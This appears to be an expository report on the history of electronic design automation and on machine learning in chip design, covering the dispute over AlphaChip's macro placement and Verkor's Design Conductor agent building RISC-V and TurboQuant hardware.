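According to Gelsinger and colleagues, tools moved upward from layout to circuits and then to logic, and at each level Intel automated checking first and synthesis much later. They explain that somebody built a tool whenever the old way of doing a task became too laborious, and checking was usually the most laborious part. Demand for labour-saving tools must have affected the order, but analog design long remained manual, which suggests that demand alone wasn't enough.

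### What people had to invent first

IBM's wiring program depended on an earlier decision to build the whole 7000 series from standard cards, panels and frames. Without these parts, a design change could make months of programming useless. Kloomok and colleagues list this risk among the system's disadvantages even with the standard parts.

Later steps in automation required larger changes to how engineers worked. They used to check a circuit's logic and speed together. Intel's designers, inspired by Carver Mead and Lynn Conway's textbook from around 1980, adopted strict clocking rules that required signals to settle before the next step began. One group could then check the logic while ignoring delays, and another could make sure that the delays fit within a clock cycle.

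Gelsinger and colleagues credit the leap in design productivity to the combination of synthesis software, CMOS circuits and a hardware description language, and say that none of the three could have achieved it alone. In CMOS circuits, a gate gives correct output levels whatever the sizes of its transistors. In the older NMOS circuits, the sizes had to be in the right ratio, so designers tailored gates individually. CMOS made it sensible to use a library of standard cells instead. The hardware description language had to be exact enough in meaning for software to translate it into gates. Intel defined its own in 1985 and 1986 and used it for about twenty years.

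IBM similarly changed its chips to make tests easier for software to generate. Its programs could generate good tests for logic without memory but could barely handle circuits with storage elements, because the number of possible states grew exponentially with the number of those elements. Edward Eichelberger proposed linking the storage elements into a chain through which a tester could load and read them, so that the test program had to deal only with the logic in between. This added some circuitry and imposed strict rules on designers, but it made the problem one that IBM's software could solve.

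Under these restrictions, circuits were typically less dense than those designed with clever NMOS tricks. Every project group at Intel also wanted its own special cells, and Gelsinger and colleagues remember work on the common library as one of the most political assignments in the company.

A standard card is a modest idea, but synchronous design, hardware description languages and Eichelberger's scan chain changed how engineers worked and judged designs. These three come close to radical innovation in method, and people invented them before software took over the routine work that followed. So the usual claim describes the order in which software took over tasks but omits the human inventions that made some of those tasks possible to automate. Most of these inventions limited designers' choices and made the results easier to check.

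### Comparing the order with the task ratings

| Task | When software took it over | What a program could score |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring IBM's panels | 1958 | Wire length and noise |
| Placing cards and chips | In stages, from the 1960s to the 1980s | Estimated wire length and crowding |
| Designing control logic from RTL | 1980s | Same function, then delay and size |
| Designing a processor's datapath | Mostly by hand at Intel in 1993 | Same function, then delay and size |
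| Writing the RTL for a new processor | Still done by people around 2015 | Agreement with a reference, then PPA |
| Designing analog circuits | Still mostly by hand around 2015 | Some of what designers care about |

Of the eleven tasks rated earlier, software had taken over much of placement and much of the work of moving a digital design to a new manufacturing process. To move a design, engineers can rerun synthesis on the same RTL with the new process's cell library. People still handled the tasks that needed a new method. This fits the usual claim, but it fits the rival view about scoring nearly as well, because the tasks software took over also had an agreed score.

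Comparing analog and digital circuits helps separate the two explanations. Moving an analog circuit to a new manufacturing process takes no more novelty than moving a digital one, yet Gielen and Rutenbar (2000), in *Computer-Aided Design of Analog and Mixed-Signal Integrated Circuits*, describe it as a large burden on designers. The two tasks were about equally novel, but the analog one was harder to automate.

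Neither view easily explains why people kept writing the RTL for simple processors, whose designs are familiar and can be checked against a reference simulator. Gelsinger and colleagues, writing around 2010, report that no synthesis above RTL had emerged for processors. This is probably because randomly generated code almost never produces a working processor, and before language models, software had no good way to suggest code that was likely to work.

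### Why analog design stayed manual

Much analog work is incremental. For example, a designer may take a known amplifier circuit and adjust its transistors for a new specification. The circuits are small, often a few dozen devices per block, but designing them takes a lot of labour. The Technical University of Munich's page *Design Automation for Analog Circuits* says analog parts cover about 20% of chip area on average but require about 40% of the design effort, and cause half of the design errors that engineers find after the first chips come back. *Optimized is Not Always Optimal* (Scheible, 2022) says analog parts often take more than 90% of the effort on chips that mix analog and digital parts, such as those in cars. The two figures probably cover different kinds of chips, but either would give a company a strong reason to automate.

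Research on automatic sizing of analog circuits dates to the mid-1980s, according to *High-level modeling and synthesis of analog integrated systems* (Martens and Gielen, 2007). Gielen and Rutenbar cite an industry roadmap that placed the takeoff of analog synthesis some time after 2000. *A Computer-Aided Design and Synthesis Environment for Analog Integrated Circuits* (Van der Plas, Gielen and Sansen, 2002) presents AMGIE as the first system to go from specifications to a verified layout, for circuits of moderate complexity. Twenty years later, Scheible still described analog design as largely manual.

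This can still fit the view that scoring decides the order, because although SPICE had been scoring analog circuits for decades, its score was incomplete. Digital circuits treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so small disturbances do no harm, but in an analog circuit every disturbance alters the signal. Scheible lists temperature differences that often exceed 100 degrees across a chip, manufacturing variations of more than 10%, mechanical stress in the silicon, and interference between neighbouring parts. Several of these depend on the layout, which doesn't exist yet when the designer simulates the circuit. Xu, Li and colleagues wrote in *Performance-Driven Analog Layout Automation* (2024) that there was often still no viable way to optimise analog performance directly during layout.

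Designers also have requirements that nobody has formally specified. According to Scheible and Lienig's *Automation of Analog IC Layout* (2015), many exist only as notes or as an expert's experience, each application brings new ones, and some contradict one another. An optimiser can only improve what its score measures, so it may return a layout that scores very well but that an experienced designer would reject. Analog designers have a reputation for distrusting synthesis tools, and Scheible argues that their distrust is a rational response to this problem. Scheible and Lienig conclude that engineers must first express such requirements formally and then learn to check them before software can design to meet them. Intel followed the same order in digital design, with checking before synthesis.

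For the nearer term, they suggested relying more on generators, scripts in which an expert records how to lay out a particular kind of circuit. Like a model that learns by imitation, a generator needs no score, but it can only reproduce solutions that somebody has already worked out.

Gielen and Rutenbar also point to the smaller analog market, which made tools harder to pay for, and to the lack of an analog equivalent of RTL that would hide the details of individual transistors. These other causes make analog design an imperfect test of the scoring view. It is stronger evidence against the claim that incremental work is generally automated first, because the work was incremental, expensive and the subject of decades of research, yet stayed mostly manual. AI systems have since begun to propose analog circuits.

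### Does "routine" just mean "already automated"?

Igor Markov said in an interview with Tom's Hardware that people once regarded finding a path for a wire as a distinctly human ability, and it is now undergraduate coursework. They also considered logic synthesis too abstract for a machine, and ordinary program code now does it. In his view, "EDA has always been a type of AI" because it automated what people did. This history could undermine the argument that routine work is automated first. If engineers call a task routine only after software has taken it over, the argument is true by definition and predicts nothing. The definition used by Autor and colleagues is open to this objection, because under it a task is routine if a machine can do it by following programmed rules.

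The way to answer this objection is to classify tasks before anyone knows whether software will automate them. In 1958, Kloomok and colleagues named wiring, checking and the assignment of parts as routine. They were already automating several of these tasks, so this is weak evidence of foresight, though they left physical placement and the simplification of logic to future papers. Gielen and Rutenbar provide a better example. In 2000 they called many analog design tasks "routine and repetitive" while reporting that almost no robust commercial tools existed to do them, so engineers do use the word for work that software has not taken over.

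It is safer still to avoid the word and ask, at a given date, whether the method is known and whether a program can score the result. Anyone could have answered both questions about wiring in 1955. Someone who looked only at novelty would have wrongly predicted that analog design would be automated early. A claim that can fail in this way isn't circular. Markov's examples do show that people's impressions of which tasks need human judgement are a poor guide. Routing had a clear measure all along but lacked an algorithm.

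### What happened to the designers

The histories from IBM and Intel do not track how many designers the companies employed, but growth in design effort gives some indication. Scheible estimates that productivity in digital design, measured as devices designed per person-year, rises by just over 20% a year. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows by about 41% a year. The effort per chip then grows by a factor of

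1.41 / 1.20 ≈ 1.18 a year,

which comes to roughly tenfold over 15 years. Scheible gives the same figure for the growth in development cost. For the most complex chips, then, automation did not keep up with the growth in what companies wanted to design. Markov likewise says that AI is now getting more output from teams without making them smaller.

Automation also changed designers' jobs. IBM's system eliminated much of the drafting but created work for the clerks who coded the sketches. Engineers at Intel had been expected to handle everything from architecture to layout, until the separation of logic from timing created two specialties, logic designers and circuit designers. Hardware description languages then turned the logic designers into programmers. New tools did not always change habits by themselves. Pentium layout designers had an editor that worked with symbols for transistors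 and wires, but they kept drawing individual shapes. Their productivity tripled within weeks after they got some basic training and a few extra tools.

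## How well does machine learning do chip layout and design-space search?

By the 2000s, placement software could position millions of logic cells, but engineers still arranged macros, which are large components such as memories, mostly by hand. Logic cells are so small that software can treat each one as a point and move it gradually toward a better position, but moving a macro may force several others to move because it takes up much more space. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers spent months on a modern layout and waited up to 72 hours for software to evaluate each attempt.

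A paper in *Nature* presented a Google program, later named AlphaChip, that uses reinforcement learning to arrange a chip's macros in under six hours. AlphaChip is probably the best-known use of machine learning in chip design and certainly the most disputed. Macro placement requires little novelty and is easy to score, and both traits predict early automation, so this case can't show which matters more. The dispute is mainly useful for learning how good a quick score has to be.

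### How AlphaChip builds a layout

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of modules and lay out each one separately. The modules in Google's tests had up to a few hundred macros and millions of small cells each. AlphaChip covers the module with a grid, on average about 30 squares by 30, and works as follows:

1. Take the largest macro that does not yet have a position.
2. Rule out every square where it would overlap another macro or make the area too crowded.
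3. Use a neural network to give each remaining square a probability, and draw one square according to those probabilities.
4. Repeat until all the macros are in place.
5. Position the small cells roughly, in a few thousand clusters. The program treats connections as springs that pull clusters together, and pushes overlapping clusters apart.
6. Score the whole arrangement, and adjust the network so that choices that led to good scores become more likely.

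There are more than 10^2,500 ways to arrange 1,000 clusters on 1,000 squares, while Mirhoseini and colleagues put the number of states in Go at 10^360. The program also gets no reward until it has placed the last macro, so it has little information about which of a few hundred choices made the layout good or bad. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for low sample efficiency, meaning it needs a great many layouts to learn from.

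The network must also take account of which components connect to which. AlphaChip represents the module as a graph, in which each point is a macro or a cluster of cells and each line is a connection. Every point i has a list of numbers v_i, which starts out from its type, size and position. The program then repeats two updates:

e_ij = f(v_i, v_j, w_ij)

v_i = average of e_ij over all the neighbours j of i

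Here e_ij is a list of numbers for the line between i and j, w_ij is a weight for the connection, and f is a small neural network. After one round, a memory's numbers reflect the parts it connects to directly, and after several rounds they also reflect parts further away.

Google first trained this graph network on an easier task, predicting a layout's score. For training data, Google generated and scored 10,000 layouts of five modules. The engineers then removed the prediction layer and used the rest as the front end of the network that chooses positions.

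### Wirelength and the reward

Reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of scored layouts. If a full evaluation takes ten hours, 10,000 of them would keep one machine busy for more than eleven years. AlphaChip therefore learns from a proxy objective that takes a fraction of a second to compute:

reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Wirelength is the half-perimeter estimate that IBM's annealing program used in 1983. Congestion is estimated by drawing a simple route for every wire, comparing the routes with the room available in each square, and averaging the most crowded tenth of the squares. Density measures how full the squares are. The weights λ and γ were both 0.01 in the *Nature* paper. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the earlier preprint by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), left density out of the reward and used it only to rule out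 squares.

Suppose one wire has to connect three pins at (2, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 6), measured in grid squares. The smallest rectangle around them is 7 − 2 = 5 wide and 6 − 1 = 5 high, so the estimated length is 5 + 5 = 10. The estimate is exact here, because a wire with a junction at (4, 3) reaches the three pins with branches of length 4, 3 and 3. If the program moves the macro with the second pin so that the pin sits at (5, 3), the rectangle shrinks to 3 by 5 and the estimate falls to 8.

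If four pins sit at the corners of the original five-by-five square, the rectangle is the same, so the estimate is still 10, but the shortest wiring that connects them has length 15. Google's formula adds 1 to each width and height and multiplies the estimate by a correction factor that grows with the number of pins. The estimate still leaves out crowding and timing.

### Learning from earlier chips

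Annealing starts afresh on every design, but AlphaChip can be trained on other designs first. Its inventors regard this as its main advantage. For the *Nature* results, they pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 modules of Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running AI models, and then trained it further on each new module for at most six hours.

A pre-trained network could lay out a new module in under a second with no further training. After 12 hours of training on that module, it scored better than a network trained on it for 24 hours without pre-training. Results improved as Google enlarged the pre-training set from 2 modules to 5 and then to 20. Incremental work usually has past examples like these to train on. Each TPU, for instance, contains memory controllers and data buffers much like those in the last one.

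### What Google reported in 2021

Google tested AlphaChip on five TPU modules that were not in the pre-training set, and compared its layouts with those that Google's engineers had made for the chip itself. A commercial tool placed the small cells and measured the results. In the table, "worst lateness" (worst negative slack) is how far the slowest signal misses its deadline, and "total lateness" (total negative slack) is the sum of all the misses. Each entry gives the engineers' figure, then AlphaChip's, and lower is better throughout.

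| Module | Worst lateness (picoseconds) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Power (watts) | Wire (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170.0 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

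The paper describes AlphaChip's layouts as "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. That is roughly fair for worst lateness, power and wire length. Total lateness was worse on three of the five modules, but this measure varies so much from run to run that the differences are hard to interpret.

Google also compared AlphaChip with two other programs. RePlAce, an academic placer, treats components as electric charges that repel one another. It ran in under an hour, but three of its five layouts missed the limits on timing or congestion. Simulated annealing produced layouts with 14.4% more estimated wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than AlphaChip's, although Google gave it more computing time. For the production chip, the engineers finished AlphaChip's layouts with a round of annealing, which shortened the wire by about 1%. They later replaced this step with a faster one.

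### The dispute

The first technical challenge came from a second team at Google, which included Igor Markov. The team gave annealing two more kinds of move and better starting positions, and found that it usually reached better scores than AlphaChip in less time. They also found that older methods clearly beat AlphaChip on 17 public test circuits. Google declined to publish the paper.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts missing from Google's public code and ran the completed code on open designs. Simulated annealing, a commercial placer from Cadence and human designers all did better than Google's method. The team also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial tool when it grouped the small cells, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Using those positions improved key results by 7–10% in the team's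 tests.

Markov reviewed both studies together in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He objects that AlphaChip places macros one at a time and cannot correct an early mistake, whereas annealing can keep swapping and shifting them. He adds that its coarse grid forces small macros apart. Its reward includes no timing analysis, so in his view Google had no good grounds for crediting it with better timing. He also criticizes Google for relying on five confidential modules, using no standard public tests, and leaving pre-training out of the six-hour runtime. He reports allegations of research misconduct from a lawsuit against Google.

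AlphaChip's inventors answered in Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), *That Chip Has Sailed*. They deny any misconduct. They also point out that Markov did not disclose his part in the Google study he was citing or his job at Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that an internal committee had found the study's conclusions unsupported by its data. Against the San Diego tests they made four main objections:

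- The team had not pre-trained AlphaChip, which they compare to judging the Go program AlphaGo on a version that had never seen a game.
- It had used 26 processes to collect practice layouts, where Google had used 512, and half as many graphics processors.
- It had stopped some training runs too early.
- Its designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google's used processes below 7 nanometres.

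*Nature* attached a warning to the original paper in September 2023 and began a second review. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the AlphaChip team. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov was not satisfied, because the addendum's new result came from another confidential module.

Google released AlphaChip's pre-trained weights at the same time, which made it possible to test the most serious of the four objections. The San Diego team did so in the revised version of its study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. This time the team used 256 collecting processes, doubled the recommended length of training, and added designs in an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Results for BlackParrot, an open four-core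 processor, in the 45-nanometre process show the general pattern:

| Method | Proxy score (lower is better) | Wire after routing (metres) | Power (watts) | Total lateness (nanoseconds) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, not pre-trained | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4.82 | 1,203 | 57 |
| AlphaChip, Google's weights | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4.57 | 1,487 | 64 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4.51 | 3,013 | 11 |
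| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4.49 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4.43 | 356 | 0.3 |
| Human designer | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4.47 | 322 | Under 12 |

Pre-training helped AlphaChip, as Goldie and colleagues claimed, but did not make it the best method. It cut the wire by almost a third here, and without it AlphaChip failed to learn at all on one large design. Across three designs, each in three manufacturing processes, layouts from Cadence's placer needed the least wire in eight of the nine cases. Annealing's layouts needed less wire than those from pre-trained AlphaChip in seven, although AlphaChip's had less total lateness in slightly more than half. On the two larger designs, human layouts were better than AlphaChip's in five of six cases. Counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours on BlackParrot, annealing about 900, and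 Cadence's placer fewer than three.

On the one 7-nanometre design that Google has made public, the San Diego team's AlphaChip runs scored 0.761, better than Google's own published runs at 0.787 (lower is better). This suggests that the team did not handicap AlphaChip by running it badly. Annealing scored 0.750, better than both.

### What is still contested

Nobody outside Google can test AlphaChip on TPU modules, the designs it was trained for. It may do less well on public designs, so tests on them could understate its performance. Markov worries that tests of the released weights could instead overstate it, because Google has not published the pre-training data, which could include a public test circuit.

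The San Diego tests also cover the method as *Nature* described it, which places the small cells by treating the wires between them as springs. Google has recommended a newer program, DREAMPlace, for that step since 2021, so the current version of Google's method may be better than the one Cheng and colleagues ran. Everyone involved has a stake in the outcome; Cheng and Kahng, for instance, helped create RePlAce, a competing program.

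Goldie and colleagues also describe a comparison that Google ran in May 2020, in which its engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU modules without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. This contradicts the San Diego results for Cadence's placer, at least for TPU modules of that time. Software licences prevent Google from publishing the details, so outsiders can't tell how far the designs or the tools' settings explain the difference.

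Google has continued to use AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip module layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip's layouts needed less wire than those of Google's engineers, by a margin that grew with each of the three TPU generations, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

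Markov suggests that Google might be using an inferior tool on parts of the chip where it does no harm, because companies like to use their own products. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip. Their reply is partly persuasive, since Google would hardly use 25 layouts that made an important chip worse. But the production record compares AlphaChip with Google's engineers, while the critics mainly claim that annealing or a commercial placer would have done as well or better with much less computing. Google has not published a comparison with these methods on a production chip that would settle this.

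Other recent work does not settle the question either. *Re2MaP* (2025) compares its own placer with seven earlier ones after full routing, but not with AlphaChip. Markov cites a 2024 comparison from China of seven placement methods on 20 circuits, in which the machine-learning methods did worse than RePlAce and related methods on measures of the final chip. That team was unable to include AlphaChip.

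### When the score and the chip disagree

The BlackParrot table shows that a better proxy score doesn't necessarily mean better timing, which is a more general problem than how the placers rank. Annealing got the best proxy score but the worst timing, while the human designer got the worst proxy score but the best timing.

The parts of the score explain some of this. Google's public code weights the three terms differently from the *Nature* paper, and with the weights that Google's engineers recommended to the San Diego team the scores break down as

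AlphaChip: 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970

H: 0.054 + 0.5 × 1.158 + 0.5 × 1.260 = 1.263

where the terms are wirelength, density and congestion. The human layout had the shorter estimated wires. It lost only because it packed components more tightly and because the quick estimate predicted more crowded wiring. Yet the routing software completed both layouts without breaking any spacing rules. Most of AlphaChip's apparent lead thus came from avoiding crowding that the router could handle anyway. On the 7-nanometre version of the design, the human layout again scored worse but needed 27% less wire.

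Cheng and colleagues also measured the relationship directly. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, a smaller processor, and computed the Kendall rank correlation between the proxy score and each final measure. This number is +1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, two layouts picked at random fall in the same order on both rankings with probability

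(1 + correlation) / 2.

The proxy score's correlation was 0.40 with wire, 0.32 with power and 0.09 with total lateness. So of two layouts, the one with the better proxy score had less wire about 70% of the time, but less total lateness only about 55% of the time.

Goldie and colleagues reply that weak positive correlations are normal in machine learning. Language models, for example, learn by guessing the next word, which is a very noisy guide to what people want from them. They also object that an earlier version of this test left out all layouts above a certain score. This objection has some merit, because restricting the range of scores tends to lower a correlation, and the proxy may well be good at telling terrible layouts from decent ones. However, a search spends most of its effort choosing among decent layouts. In nine AlphaChip runs on Ariane, the proxy scores were within about 3%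 of one another, while total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

More computing power cannot fix this. If the score barely distinguishes good timing from bad, a longer search mainly improves the score rather than the timing. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for placement programs, therefore reports three measures that take progressively longer to compute: a fast wirelength estimate for the macros alone, a slower one that includes the small cells, and power, performance and area (PPA). Exact simulation can take several hours per layout.

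Another approach is to learn the score from human experts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* says that placement quality also depends on power delivery, clearance around macros and electrical effects that wirelength misses. It favours inferring a reward from experts' layouts over copying their moves one by one, because small errors add up over a long sequence of moves. Analog designers had a similar problem with requirements that nobody had written down. Macro placement has a much better measure of quality than analog layout does, but both measures are incomplete.

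### Searching over the settings of existing tools

A less ambitious use of machine learning is to search over the settings of existing placement and routing programs. Zang and colleagues describe placers like AlphaChip as specialised solvers that optimise one measure within one stage and cannot account for effects between stages, such as how a change in the RTL affects congestion later. A search over settings can cover many stages because it only requires running the tools and measuring the final result.

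Engineers choose settings for the layout software, such as how tightly to pack the cells, how much effort to put into timing, and the order in which to try repairs. Fifteen settings with four options each give about a billion combinations, and one run on a large module can take a day. A search program runs a batch of combinations and compares the results to predict which ones are worth trying next. AutoDMP, for example, adjusts the settings of DREAMPlace by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far and favours settings that look promising or have been little explored.

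The best-known commercial products are DSO.ai from Synopsys, released in 2020, and Cerebrus from Cadence, released in 2021. Both use reinforcement learning and can apply what they learned on one project to the next. The engineer sets the goals, such as a clock speed and a power limit, and the program runs many versions of the design flow in parallel.

The reported gains are the vendors' own figures. Synopsys announced in early 2023 that customers had taken 100 designs to tape-out with DSO.ai, and claimed productivity gains of more than three times and up to 25% lower power. When Cadence launched Cerebrus, it claimed up to ten times the productivity and up to 20% better power, performance and area. The "up to" figures are best cases, and the tools improve a design less when an expert has already tuned its settings than when they start from the defaults. The number of tape-outs is better evidence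 that engineers find the tools useful, though it doesn't measure how much the tools improved each design.

These programs can run far fewer trials than AlphaChip, perhaps hundreds rather than tens of thousands. In exchange, they can score each trial by the timing and power that the design tools report at the end of the flow, so they largely avoid the problem with the proxy. They also start from tools that already produce good layouts and only have to improve on them, which makes this highly incremental design work.

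### Adders and standard cells

Nvidia has applied reinforcement learning to smaller problems, where scoring a design accurately takes less computation. PrefixRL, which the company's researchers published in 2021, designs adders, the circuits that add two binary numbers.

An adder has to work out the carries. Whether a carry enters the 64th position may depend on all 63 positions below it. A circuit can pass the carry along one position at a time, which takes little area but is slow. It can also work on groups of positions. For each group, the circuit computes two bits: g is 1 if the group produces a carry itself, and p is 1 if the group would pass on a carry that came in from below. It merges an upper group with the lower group next to it by the rule

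g = g_upper OR (p_upper AND g_lower)

p = p_upper AND p_lower

Designers can merge adjacent groups in any order, and different orders give different adders. Merging in pairs, then pairs of pairs, reaches all 64 positions in six levels but takes many more merging circuits than the simple chain. There are far more arrangements between these extremes than anyone could try, and people had already invented several well-known ones.

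PrefixRL starts from a complete adder and adds or removes one merging circuit at a time. After each change, a synthesis program turns the design into actual gates, and the reward is the improvement in area and delay. The simpler scores that researchers had often used, such as the number of merging circuits and levels, are poor predictors of the final area and delay. Running synthesis at every step took a lot of computation, and Nvidia reported more than 32,000 hours of graphics-processor time for the 64-bit case.

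Nvidia reported that its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a leading commercial tool. In 2022 it reported that its Hopper graphics processors contained nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed this way. An adder is a tiny part of such a chip, so making adders 25% smaller shrinks the whole chip by much less. But a company can copy a better adder thousands of times without repeating the search.

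NVCell, another Nvidia tool from 2021, lays out the standard cells that synthesis picks from. A chip company needs a new library of these cells for each manufacturing process because the factory's spacing rules change, even though each cell's function stays the same. NVCell uses annealing to arrange the transistors and a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, to propose wiring. A reinforcement-learning program then fixes wiring that breaks the rules.

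Nvidia's researchers reported that NVCell produced layouts as small as or smaller than existing ones for over 90% of the single-row cells in an industrial library. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, said in a 2022 talk that moving a library to a new process had taken about ten people most of a year. He said NVCell could do 92% of the cells in a few days on a couple of graphics processors, leaving people to do the rest. These figures, too, come from the company that built the tool.

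If Nvidia's reports are accurate, machine learning has a clearer advantage on adders and standard cells than on macro placement. All three tasks involve improving familiar designs, but adders and standard cells are small enough for a computer to check each attempt properly. AlphaChip's layouts are large, so it had to learn from a rough estimate. The comparison is only suggestive, because cells and adders also differ from macros in other ways, and no outside group has tested Nvidia's tools as thoroughly as the San Diego team tested AlphaChip. It does fit the view that fast, accurate scoring helps machine learning even among tasks that are about equally routine.

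Older algorithms remain strong because they can optimise the same score as a learned method, and annealing has been refined for forty years. A learned method has to gain enough from past designs to justify the computation used to train it, and AlphaChip has not yet done so on public designs. NVCell combines the two approaches, using annealing and evolutionary search for most of the work and reinforcement learning to fix design-rule violations.

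## Can AI agents carry out a routine chip project from specification to layout?

AlphaChip and the settings-search programs each work on part of a flow that engineers have already set up. An agent built on a language model can also do the work between the tools, such as writing RTL, simulating it, reading the error messages and changing the code. Before language models, software had no good way to suggest code that might work, which is probably why people still wrote the RTL even for simple processors around 2015.

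### A processor in twelve hours

Verkor's Design Conductor is the best-documented attempt at a whole project. The company's 219-word specification asked for a small processor, VerCore, that runs RISC-V, an instruction set anyone may use. Besides the five stages and the 1.6 GHz target, it set a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average. The agent also had OpenROAD, a free set of layout programs, and Spike, a program that simulates a RISC-V processor. Krishna and colleagues describe what it did next:

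1. It wrote a design proposal, which set out what each of the five stages would do and how the processor would handle instructions that depend on one another. It kept revising this document as problems turned up.
2. It reviewed the proposal before writing any code. For the multiplier, it traced seven cases one clock cycle at a time, such as a multiplication next to a branch, and listed two major concerns and three minor ones.
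3. It wrote the RTL for each module along with a testbench, and fixed the module until the tests passed.
4. It ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with Spike's. When they differed, it turned the recorded signals into a table and wrote short Python scripts to find the first wrong value. It found the instructions that the processor had failed to discard after a jump in this way.
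5. It ran synthesis and layout, read the timing reports, changed the RTL to shorten the slowest paths, and repeated the process.

One decision in the last step shows how the agent used its tools. When a branch instruction sends the processor to another place in the program, the processor loses the time it spent fetching the wrong instructions. Some versions of VerCore lost one cycle on each such branch, and others lost two. If one instruction in six is a branch of this kind, and nothing else causes delays, the averages are

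1 + (1/6 × 1) = 1.17 cycles per instruction

1 + (1/6 × 2) = 1.33 cycles per instruction

so the two-cycle version needs a clock about 14% faster to keep up. But losing only one cycle requires an earlier decision, which puts more logic on a path that already limits the clock. Design Conductor did not estimate which effect was larger. It built the variants all the way to finished layouts and compared them, and the one-cycle version won. Krishna and colleagues point out that the original five-stage MIPS processor made the same choice.

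Verkor stopped the agent after 12 hours, when it reached a spending limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. By then the agent had a layout that ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target. VerCore scored 3,261 on the benchmark, a score Verkor compares to that of an old 1.2 GHz Intel Celeron.

The design is a conventional textbook exercise, a five-stage processor that handles instructions one at a time and in order, as the specification required. The layout used ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, so someone would have to redo it with a real factory's cells before making the chip. Tom's Hardware noted that VerCore had "no physical silicon", like other AI-designed processors, and Verkor has reported no manufactured version since.

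### What the models got wrong

Krishna and colleagues report that the models lacked an experienced architect's ability to predict what would be slow. They often made the paths too long in the forwarding circuits, which pass a result straight to the next instruction that needs it, and detected the problem only from the timing report. Once, when the design missed its timing target, the agent began dividing the processor into more stages before checking for a simpler cause.

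The models also treated Verilog like ordinary software. In an ordinary program, the lines run one after another, so removing some usually saves time. Verilog describes hardware whose parts all operate at once, and a signal's delay depends on the gates and wires it passes through. But the agent once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would give a shorter path through the chip. Krishna and colleagues blame the large amount of ordinary software in the models' training data. The timing reports eventually revealed these mistakes, so they wasted time and money but did not spoil the design.

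A vague specification caused more lasting problems. Without the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches and forwarding much worse. With the limit, it added a cycle counter to its testbench and checked its own work. The specification also included the goal of the highest possible benchmark score, which depends on cycles per instruction, so in principle the limit was redundant. It probably helped because the agent could check every change against a definite number, whereas "as high as possible" gives no threshold for rejecting a design.

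Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported major progress on all three weaknesses, using a redesigned system and models released in April 2026. Its main example is VerTQ, a circuit for TurboQuant, which Google had announced in March as a way to compress the data a language model stores while it writes. Verkor gave the agent about a page of instructions, the TurboQuant paper and an existing software version. In 80 hours, the agent chose an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and fitted the design to an FPGA, a chip whose logic and wiring engineers configure after manufacture.

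VerTQ was harder to check than VerCore. To save space, the agent used less precise arithmetic in places, so the design's results differed slightly from those of the reference software. The agent then had to trace each difference to see whether it came from harmless rounding or a bug. At least one came from a bug, in a circuit that approximated an exponential too crudely. Verkor also had few simulation servers, so it tested the complete language model with a context of only 64 tokens, although the company mentions wanting to test 32,000.

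Some critics had suggested that the models' training data may have included open RISC-V processors, which would make VerCore partly an imitation. This objection deserves more credit than Krishna and colleagues give it in calling it "specious", because learning by imitation is one of the main reasons to expect familiar work to be automated first. VerTQ is a better answer to the critics, because Verkor knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant.

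The second system still made odd choices. It proposed complicated RTL changes where a small edit to a layout script would have been enough, and it sometimes aimed for an unrealistic clock speed. Krishna and colleagues now call human review "the major bottleneck". The only remedy they have found is for designers to think through their limits on power, performance and area before the agent starts.

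### How often agents succeed

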